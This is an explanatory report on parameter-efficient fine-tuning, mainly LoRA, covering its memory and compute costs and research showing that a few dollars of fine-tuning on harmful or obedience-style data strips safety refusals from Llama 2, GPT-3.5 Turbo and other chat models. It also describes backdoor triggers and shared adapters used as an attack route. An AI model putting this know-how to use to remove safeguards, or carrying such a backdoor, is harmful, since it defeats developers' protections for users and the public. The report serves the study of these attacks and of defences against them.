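# Low-cost fine-tuning of language models and the defences proposed to keep them safe

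## Fine-tuning, refusals and who controls the training

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller set of examples. Companies and individuals use it to adapt a general language model to a minority language, a legal drafting style or a programming task without paying to train their own model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) lowers the cost further by leaving almost all of the model fixed and training a small add-on, called an adapter. The best-known form of PEFT is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In the autumn of 2023, several research groups showed that cheap fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals of harmful requests, and researchers have since proposed dozens of defences. What a defence can achieve depends on what fine-tuning changes inside a model and on who controls the training.

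### Weights and training steps

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes the weights as the values that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A stack of layers transforms the tokens into successive sets of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

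Training changes the weights. A single step takes a small batch of examples, each a prompt *x* with a desired answer *y*, and measures how badly the current weights predict that answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write out the usual measure, the loss:

loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the *t*-th token of the desired answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The training program then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. After enough steps, the model gives the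 desired answers a high probability.

Developers use steps of this kind throughout a model's development, with very different data and on very different scales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. Pre-training comes first and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, with billions or trillions of examples. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been specifically trained in how to respond to requests. Post-training follows and uses far less computation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training makes highly rated ones more likely. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is part of post-training. Fine-tuning by a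 customer or downloader comes later and acts on the same weights, and nothing in the calculation protects the ones that safety training used.

OpenAI took safety measures at both stages of training gpt-oss, its open-weight model from August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pre-training data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. The filtering limits what the model can learn. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse certain unsafe requests, which affects how the model uses what it has learned.

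### What a refusal is, and what it leaves in place

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. When Qi and colleagues asked the safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 how to break into someone's house, it began with "I cannot fulfill your request" and continued to refuse for 325 tokens. The opening words vary little. On a test set of 330 harmful instructions, the model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a safety-trained version of Google's Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

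On that test, safety training cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to zero for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 2.1% for Gemma. Qi and colleagues got a similar improvement without safety training by forcing the base models to start each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The harmful share fell to 2.1% for Llama 2 and 1.0% for Gemma. Ordinary text rarely follows such an apology with the refused content, so the model has already learned in pre-training to continue with a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed by making the first few tokens of a refusal more likely.

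A typical example in safety fine-tuning pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and the loss falls as soon as the refusal becomes likely. The loss doesn't measure whether the weights still hold the information needed for a harmful answer, so there is little pressure to change more than the refusal. Qi and colleagues point out a related gap in reinforcement learning. Once a model almost always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuations that the training would penalise. When they supplied safety-trained models with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

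Research on models' internals is consistent with this. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) located stored facts in Llama 3.1 before and after post-training. They ran the model on a true statement and a false one, copied activations from the first run into the second, and noted where the copy flipped the model's true-or-false answer. Across seven sets of statements, the two maps of influential locations correlated at 0.98 or higher. For refusal, however, the results differed by direction of transfer. A pattern of activations associated with refusing, taken from the post-trained model, also worked in the base model, but the base model's own pattern had only limited effect in the post-trained one. So post-training had changed how the model refuses but left its stored facts in roughly the same places. The facts tested were harmless (which country a city is in, which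 of two numbers is larger), so applying the result to dangerous knowledge is an inference, though a natural one.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar result for toxic language in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. After the model was trained against toxicity, its capabilities from pre-training were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and a simple intervention brought the toxic behaviour back.

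To keep harmful knowledge out of a model, developers therefore have to act earlier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous biology from the data before pre-training. The resulting models lacked that knowledge and were slow to acquire it later, but they could still use such information when someone placed it in the prompt. The approach is better suited to specialised knowledge than to harassment or fraud, where a harmful answer draws mostly on general abilities that a useful model needs.

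### Who holds the weights, chooses the data and can intervene

Fine-tuning happens under three quite different arrangements.

| | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights | Shared adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The provider | Anyone who downloads them | The user has the base model; the adapter's author supplies the rest |
| Who chooses the data | The customer | Whoever runs the training | The adapter's author |
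| Who can intervene | The provider, at every stage | The developer until release; hosting sites, partly, after it | The sharing site, and the user who loads the adapter |

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples, the provider trains its own model on them, and the customer uses the result through the provider's servers. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) stress that the customer controls only the data, while the provider can screen or change that data, choose the training method and its settings, repair the model afterwards and watch how people use it. According to Huang and colleagues, providers usually don't repeat the safety training after every job because the safety data is so large that doing this for each customer would cost too much, and because the extra training may undo some of what the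 customer paid for.

Providers also decide when to offer or withdraw hosted services. Some of the first experiments on lost refusals used OpenAI's service. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before. Active customers have until 6 January 2027 to start new training jobs, according to a customer notice that a user posted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

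The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. The developer also cannot see who runs the model, for what purpose or with what changes, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users who run the model themselves can switch off safeguards outside it, such as filters that block harmful inputs and outputs.

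The websites that distribute models retain some control. Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but not to determined ones, who can find a copy elsewhere. Model size is also a barrier. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest open models to remain concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Low-cost fine-tuning methods weaken part of that barrier, but they don't make the models cheaper to run.

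Developers should therefore act before release. OpenAI accepts this in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which says that testing of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including by fine-tuning. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

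An adapter is a small file, so its author can post it on a public site, and anyone with the matching base model can load it or merge it permanently into the weights. Once someone with the data and skill has trained an adapter that removes a model's refusals, others can use it without training anything themselves. Some people download such an adapter for that purpose, but others may only want a better translator and not know that it also removes refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists adapter distribution as a separate route of attack because the attacker never has to interfere with the victim's training. It distinguishes two kinds of damage. A backdoor changes behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. What the paper calls safety alignment drift needs no trigger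 and changes the model's answers to harmful requests in general. Most of the defences in the following chapters address drift.

### Deliberate, accidental and benign cases

Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data that contains harmful requests with compliant answers. It can be deliberate or accidental. People who do it deliberately on open weights want a model that complies. For hosted services, Huang and colleagues add another motive: a customer might poison a model to frame the provider, whose servers would then deliver the harmful answers. They consider accidental contamination more common. For instance, a company that trains on its customer-service logs may not know what some of its customers wrote.

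Benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful content, can also weaken refusals. Huang and colleagues treat it as the limiting case of a single scale, where the share *p* of harmful examples is 0, but in practice it needs different defences. A provider that screens uploads may catch harmful examples, regardless of who added them or why. A benign dataset has none to catch, so a defence has to act on the training itself or on the finished model.

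### Measuring harm and usefulness

Nearly every paper on defences reports two measures of the model after fine-tuning. The harmfulness score measures how it responds to a test set of harmful requests. Task performance measures how well it does what the user trained it to do, such as the share of school mathematics problems for which its final answer is correct, or of film reviews it correctly labels positive or negative. A defence has to do well on both, because a provider could keep harmfulness at zero by discarding the customer's training altogether. A customer who checks only task performance could also miss a rise in harmfulness. When Huang and colleagues mixed growing shares of harmful examples into a film-review dataset, the harmfulness score climbed while accuracy on the reviews hardly changed.

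Harmfulness scores from different papers are often not comparable. Some researchers report the percentage of answers that a classifier flags as harmful. Others have a language model rate each answer on a five-point scale, and a few only search the text for stock refusal phrases. The names are also inconsistent, so "attack success rate" and "harmful score" may refer to the same quantity or to different ones.

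*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic judge called StrongREJECT. A separate language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores the average of the two ratings, each rescaled to 0–1, so ratings of 4 and 5 give 0.875.

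The ratings matter because an answer can contain no refusal and still be useless. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, most of them responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. On average, a search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. However, StrongREJECT's instructions lean towards severity. The version reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tells the judge to "err on the side of giving higher scores" when in doubt.

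Souly and colleagues found that few of their jailbreaks worked on the three models they had first chosen, which left them with too few harmful answers to grade. They added a fourth model, Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral that someone had already trained to remove its safety fine-tuning. Dolphin often gave detailed, high-quality answers to forbidden requests.

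## How low-rank adaptation works and why it is cheap

A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, and each layer has several. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every entry independently. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, leaves the matrices unchanged and trains a correction to each that takes far fewer numbers to specify.

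### The correction and its size

For an original matrix W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r* is the rank, and α is a constant the user chooses. Training changes only A and B. For an input *x*, the layer computes W₀x + (α/r)BAx, so A compresses the input to *r* numbers and B expands these into a correction to the output. At rank 8, the correction can depend on only eight combinations of the inputs and can change the output in only eight independent directions. Some defences restrict these directions.

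Before training, A contains random numbers and B contains zeros. The product is then zero, and the model starts out exactly as it was. Starting both matrices at zero would not work. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients for a single input are

∂L/∂B = (α/r) g (Ax)ᵀ

∂L/∂A = (α/r) Bᵀg xᵀ

The gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix as a factor, so if both started at zero, neither would ever change. When only B starts at zero, the first training step changes B, and A starts to change at the second step.

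Dividing BA by *r* lets users try different ranks without searching for a new learning rate each time. BA is a sum of *r* simple matrices, each a column of B multiplied by a row of A, so dividing by *r* gives their average. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that these matrices all have the same expected change at the first training step, so the expected change in their average doesn't depend on the rank. In the lab's experiments, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

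After training, the user can compute W once, store it in place of W₀ and discard A and B. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. Anyone who still has A and B can subtract their product from W to recover W₀, and can then add the product from a different adapter.

A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16,777,216 entries. A and B together have *r*(*d* + *k*) entries, so at a rank of 8 they have 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 trained numbers, or 1/256 of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the formula with the same width and rank.

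Hu and colleagues mostly adapted two matrices per layer, the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. In a model with 32 layers of this width, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this means adapting 64 matrices and training 4,194,304 numbers, about 0.06% of the model. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the adapter takes up about 8 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model.

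Practitioners now adapt every large matrix, which makes adapters bigger. Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion parameters for a rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The count is proportional to the rank, so a rank-8 adapter would have about 22 million parameters, or 44 MB.

### Where the memory goes

The small file is convenient, but the larger saving comes during training. Most training programs use an algorithm called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of each step. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on memory use in training, calculates a total of 16 bytes per parameter, which has become a standard estimate. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks this down: 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy of the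 weight and 8 for Adam's two averages.

A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB for full fine-tuning, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 GB. LoRA still stores the original weights at 2 bytes each, but it needs gradients, master copies and averages only for the adapter. When Hu and colleagues used LoRA on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, training memory fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of the fixed weights alone at 2 bytes each.

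Because the adapter takes up so little memory, further savings had to come from the fixed weights. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) stores them at 4 bits instead of 16. It divides the weights into blocks of 64, rescales each block by its largest entry and rounds each weight to one of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. It spaces these values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights usually have. The scale factors would add half a bit per weight, so QLoRA compresses them too, reducing this to 0.127 bits. The program converts each weight matrix back to 16 bits when a calculation uses it and passes gradients through it to a 16-bit adapter, leaving the stored 4-bit weights unchanged.

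The table applies this arithmetic to an adapter with 0.2% as many parameters as the model, a common size according to Dettmers and colleagues.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model: original weights | 14 GB | 14 GB | 3.6 GB |
| 7B model: everything else needed for training | 98 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| 7B model: total | 112 GB | 14 GB | 4 GB |
| 70B model: total | 1,120 GB | 142 GB | 38 GB |

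The totals leave out activations, which grow with the length and number of examples in a batch. Actual figures also depend on the software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a 70B model with a rank-16 adapter at 145 GB, close to the table's figure, but gives "560+ GB" for full fine-tuning, which is only 8 bytes per parameter. Dettmers and colleagues put full fine-tuning of a 65B model at more than 780 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter, and reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning to under 48 GB, the capacity of a single professional GPU at the time. For a 7B model, they measured 26 MB for the adapter and 5.0 GB for the 4-bit weights. The latter is somewhat above the table's estimate, presumably because some layers stay at higher precision.

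In that last setup, making the adapter smaller would have saved almost no memory. The gradients passing through the LoRA layers took 567 MB, over twenty times as much as the adapter. Gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, cut this to 18 MB per sequence but required more computation.

### What LoRA does not save

Every training step still uses all the original weights, first to compute the model's prediction and then to pass the gradient back to the adapters in earlier layers.

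Thinking Machines Lab counts the multiplications needed for a square matrix of width N. The forward calculation takes N². In full fine-tuning, the backward calculation takes another 2N², half to pass the gradient to the previous layer and half to work out how the matrix itself should change. LoRA skips the second half but adds 6Nr for its own two matrices, where r is their rank, so the total falls from 3N² to 2N² + 6Nr. For a width of 4096 and a rank of 8, that is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning, and even a much smaller adapter would still need at least two thirds.

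Real training runs often save less time than this. Hu and colleagues reported a 25% speedup on GPT-3. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning took almost the same time per step on the same eight GPUs, though the setup left most of the hardware's computing power unused. LoRA can even be slower on some hardware and software, according to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024).

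LoRA may also need more training steps than full fine-tuning. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 1.56 times as many steps at rank 8, and 1.13 times as many at rank 64, to reach the same level on a reasoning task. Total computation was 95% of that for full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 85% at rank 64. Each setting was run only once, but the results suggest that the extra steps can offset much of the computation saved per step.

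LoRA is cheap mainly because it needs fewer GPUs at once. Full fine-tuning of a 70B model needs 1,120 GB of memory, which takes at least fourteen 80 GB GPUs connected closely enough to work as one machine. LoRA needs two of these GPUs, and QLoRA needs one.

### What a typical run costs

GPU rental prices change often and differ between providers, so GPU-hours are a more stable measure. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about four operations per model parameter per token, or 3.2 × 10¹⁷ in total. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, can perform at most 312 trillion of these operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the run takes about 43 minutes. At 10%, which is nearer to what O'Neill and colleagues achieved on newer hardware, it takes just under three hours.

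If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, the run costs between $1.50 and $6. The same data would take 6 to 25 GPU-hours on a 70B model and cost $12 to $50. Longer examples, repeated passes over the data, failed runs and the search for a good learning rate all raise the cost in proportion. Even so, computing will probably cost much less than preparing good training data.

Such runs have become routine. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, using four LoRA settings for each pairing of model and dataset. They did all 80 runs, of five passes each, on a single A100 rented through Google Colab, which anyone can use from a web browser. Fine-tuning larger models was already feasible in 2023, when Dettmers and colleagues trained a 65B chatbot in 24 hours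 on one professional GPU and a 33B one in under 12 hours on a consumer GPU. The experiments that removed models' refusals that year had similarly small budgets.

### Why so few parameters are enough

It isn't obvious that a correction with 0.06% as many parameters as the model could teach it anything useful. The usual explanation draws on Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They asked how many numbers one has to adjust to fine-tune a model. Their method was to write the full list of weights θ as

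θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the original list, *z* is a short list of *n* trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads them over all the weights. They trained only *z*, tried different values of *n*, and looked for the smallest one that achieved 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. They called this the intrinsic dimension of the task.

The intrinsic dimension of RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, was 207 for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and 774 for judging whether two questions have the same meaning. Intrinsic dimension fell steadily as pre-training continued, and larger models tended to have lower values. "Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" interprets this to mean that a model learns so much about language in pre-training that a new task can be described briefly in terms of what the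 model already represents.

The 90% threshold is rather loose, since a model that scores 85% with full fine-tuning needs to reach only 76.5%. A low intrinsic dimension also isn't the same as a low rank. Random spreading generally makes a high-rank change to every matrix, even when only 207 numbers are trained. The result inspired Hu and colleagues to propose a separate hypothesis, that the change to each matrix can have a low rank, which they tested on GPT-3. When they adapted the query and value matrices, the model translated questions into database queries with 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Adapters trained at ranks 8 and 64 largely shared their strongest direction, but most of their other directions had little in common and may have been noise.

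Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning have ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical LoRA adapters. LoRA still works because a low-rank change that performs about as well often exists.

The rank an adapter needs depends on how much the model has to learn, which Thinking Machines Lab roughly estimates in bits. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a language model's loss on typical data is around 1 bit per token, which gives an upper limit on the information needed to memorise the data. By this estimate, the 8 MB adapter above could hold about 8 million tokens' worth of answers. Reinforcement learning supplies much less information, because the model gets only one score for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. Ten thousand mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide at most about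 320,000 bits if each attempt is scored right or wrong, and even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has around 3 million parameters. Teaching a model to answer requests differently probably also takes little information, especially where it can already produce the content of the answers.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on every model they tried. Biderman and colleagues then tested LoRA on harder material, training Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics with either at least about 100,000 question-answer pairs or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and code.

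LoRA clearly trailed full fine-tuning when the models were trained on raw text. After 20 billion tokens of code, the best adapter solved 22.4% of a set of programming problems, while the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3%. Full fine-tuning had reached 21.8% after only 4 billion tokens. When the models were trained on programming questions with answers, the result depended on the adapter's rank. After four passes over the data, the adapters solved 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, compared with 49.7% for the best full fine-tuning result. In mathematics, rank 64 was enough to come within two percentage points of full fine-tuning.

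Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA falls behind when a dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. But on the small and medium-sized datasets of ordinary post-training, it found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning if the adapter has enough parameters for the data and covers all layers, especially the feedforward blocks, which contain most of a model's weights. An adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse, even when a higher rank gave it the same number of parameters. Dettmers and colleagues had also found that they could match full fine-tuning only with adapters on every linear layer. In the lab's reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Very large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

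The results of these comparisons depend heavily on the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, while O'Neill and colleagues put the ratio at about 33 in their tests. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 percentage points. After both rates were tuned with the same search, LoRA led by 0.4 points, and the two methods counted as equivalent under a margin fixed in advance. LoRA was also more sensitive to a badly chosen rate. At five times the conventional rate, its accuracy fell to 68%, against 83% for full fine-tuning. The experiment covers only one task and one small model, but it gives some reason to be wary of comparisons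 that use default settings.

The broadest recent test is by O'Neill and colleagues at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, who trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of four customer projects. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA on held-out loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The gap was smaller for larger models. Raising the rank helped up to about 64 but hardly at all beyond that. For most customers, a 2% difference would not justify using several times as many GPUs.

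Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at tasks it could do before, an effect known as forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured it with three tests of common sense and school science. After sixteen passes over the programming questions, the average score was 0.61 for the rank-16 adapter, 0.51 for the rank-64 adapter and 0.41 for full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters forget less partly because they learn less, but *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting with LoRA even when both methods fitted the new task equally well.

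This is only a tendency, so it isn't a reliable safeguard. The same paper found more forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at high learning rates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA still caused a substantial drop in performance on earlier tasks, and penalising changes that mattered for those tasks recovered roughly four percentage points.

### Other parameter-efficient methods

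Bottleneck adapters, one of several predecessors of LoRA, are small extra layers that compress the activations, apply a nonlinear function and expand them again. The nonlinear step prevents the adapters from being merged into the existing matrices, so the model has to run them every time. On GPT-2 medium, Hu and colleagues found that adapters increased processing time by 2–3% for large batches but by 21–30% for single short inputs.

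Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few artificial tokens, which are placed in front of the user's text. Prefix tuning does something similar at every layer. Both leave less room for the input, and Hu and colleagues found that using too many of these tokens made performance worse. On the database task with GPT-3, artificial tokens gave 63.1% accuracy when trained at the input and 70.1% when trained at every layer. Bottleneck adapters reached 73.2%, full fine-tuning 73.8% and LoRA 74.0%.

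IA3 is smaller still. It trains vectors that scale some of the activations up or down. Two later methods modify LoRA. DoRA separates each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, applies LoRA to the direction. PiSSA starts with the strongest components of the original matrix in A and B, instead of random numbers and zeros, and keeps the rest of the matrix fixed. Thinking Machines Lab calls plain LoRA the leading method, but lists how variants such as PiSSA perform under its own test conditions as an open question.

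### Sharing and serving adapters

Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take about 35 TB to store, while one copy with 100 adapters of 35 MB each would take 354 GB. Cloud providers can also keep one base model in memory with many adapters and answer requests for different adapters in the same batch. Thinking Machines Lab notes that widely used serving software such as vLLM now supports this. The adapters must stay separate from the base model's weights, because merging one in would change the model for everyone. A provider can therefore offer thousands of customers their own version of a model for little more than the cost of running one. However, each version may respond differently to harmful requests, so a safety test of the base model doesn't show whether the customers' versions are safe.

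*Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing supply of ready-made adapters on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site best known for image models. Making a new adapter also takes less skill than it used to. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide in the documentation for its free training library, gives simple instructions for reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results. If a user merges an adapter into a model and uploads the result, the file has the ordinary size and structure. Someone with the original weights could subtract them and see that the difference has a low rank, but the merged file itself does not reveal what the adapter was for.

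## How little fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals, and why

In October 2023, three research groups published experiments in which a small amount of fine-tuning removed most refusals from widely used chat models. One group used LoRA on open weights, another uploaded data to OpenAI's hosted service, and the third fully fine-tuned eight open-weight models. Later studies report conflicting results on how often harmless data has a similar effect.

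### The experiments of 2023

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had given extensive safety training. They stored the weights at 8 bits each and trained a LoRA adapter on synthetic harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This took one GPU and less than $200, including the cost of producing the data.

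The main test had 783 harmful questions in seven categories. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of them (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuned model also rarely refused a further 103 questions about copyright, a subject absent from the training data, and its refusal rate over all the questions was 1.9%. A person read every answer, and the researchers used the higher of the human and automatic refusal counts. A simple jailbreak prompt removed far fewer refusals. With it, the original models still refused 35–55% of requests on a different test set.

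The fine-tuned 70B model scored 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, up from 62%, and 83% on a test of common sense, up from 82%. The training therefore caused no measurable loss of general ability. But neither benchmark measures how useful the harmful answers were, and nor does a refusal rate. Lermen and colleagues kept the weights, the dataset and the exact method private.

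Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that an attacker can remove a model's refusals without access to its weights. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Before and after training, they gave the model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share with the highest rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With a hundred examples, it reached 91.8%.

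Llama 2 7B needed more data. Full fine-tuning on ten examples, for five training steps, raised the same measure from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty examples raised it to 80.3%. To check GPT-4's ratings, the researchers scored 400 answers themselves and found strong agreement on whether an answer was harmful, but only moderate agreement on the exact score. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept most of its general ability after training on 100 harmful examples, scoring 7.46 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 8.00 before.

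OpenAI screened uploads at the time but blocked none of these datasets. Qi and colleagues then tried ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only encouraged obedience. The share of worst-rated answers rose from zero to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these examples, including the GPT-4 judge, which had flagged all 100 of the openly harmful ones. They also trained a backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave worst-rated answers 4.2% of the time on the ordinary test and 63.3% of the time when each request contained the trigger.

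Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, tested whether the problem was specific to a few models. They fully fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful examples, which took about one GPU-hour per model. They then asked each model 200 questions from three categories left out of the training data. Before fine-tuning, the models gave prohibited answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions. Afterwards, every model gave prohibited answers to at least 98%.

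Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make the 13B version of Llama 2 safe. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50 harmful examples, its violation rate rose from zero to 93%, and with 100 examples it reached 99.5%. Two annotators rated 76% of the answers extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful, so the model was producing harmful content as well as dropping its apologies. Its average over six general benchmarks fell from 55.8 to 55.1. Although the training data was all in English, the violation rate on translated questions reached 98.5% in Chinese and 92.5% in French, compared with about 19% before fine-tuning.

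Costs fell further within a year. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one GPU, for under $2.50, and from the 8B version in five minutes, for under $0.50. By its estimate, the same job had taken hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. Computing costs therefore no longer limit who can remove the safety training from an open-weight model of ordinary size.

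### What harmless data does to refusals

In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 for one pass on each of two benign datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of general instructions with helpful answers. After training on Alpaca, the share of worst-rated answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The increases after training on Dolly were somewhat smaller.

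These losses are much smaller than those caused by harmful data, but nobody intended them. Their size depended heavily on how the researchers trained and tested the models. When they raised the learning rate for Llama 2 from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size from 128 examples to 16, the Alpaca figure rose from 16.1% to 46.4%. The original Alpaca run produced only 5.2% harmful answers when tested on a different set of harmful instructions and scored by a search for refusal phrases. The researchers had also removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca to imitate a user who takes no precautions, so someone who used the dataset as published might have seen a smaller loss.

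GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one pass over the Alpaca dataset to 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspected that overfitting was making the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

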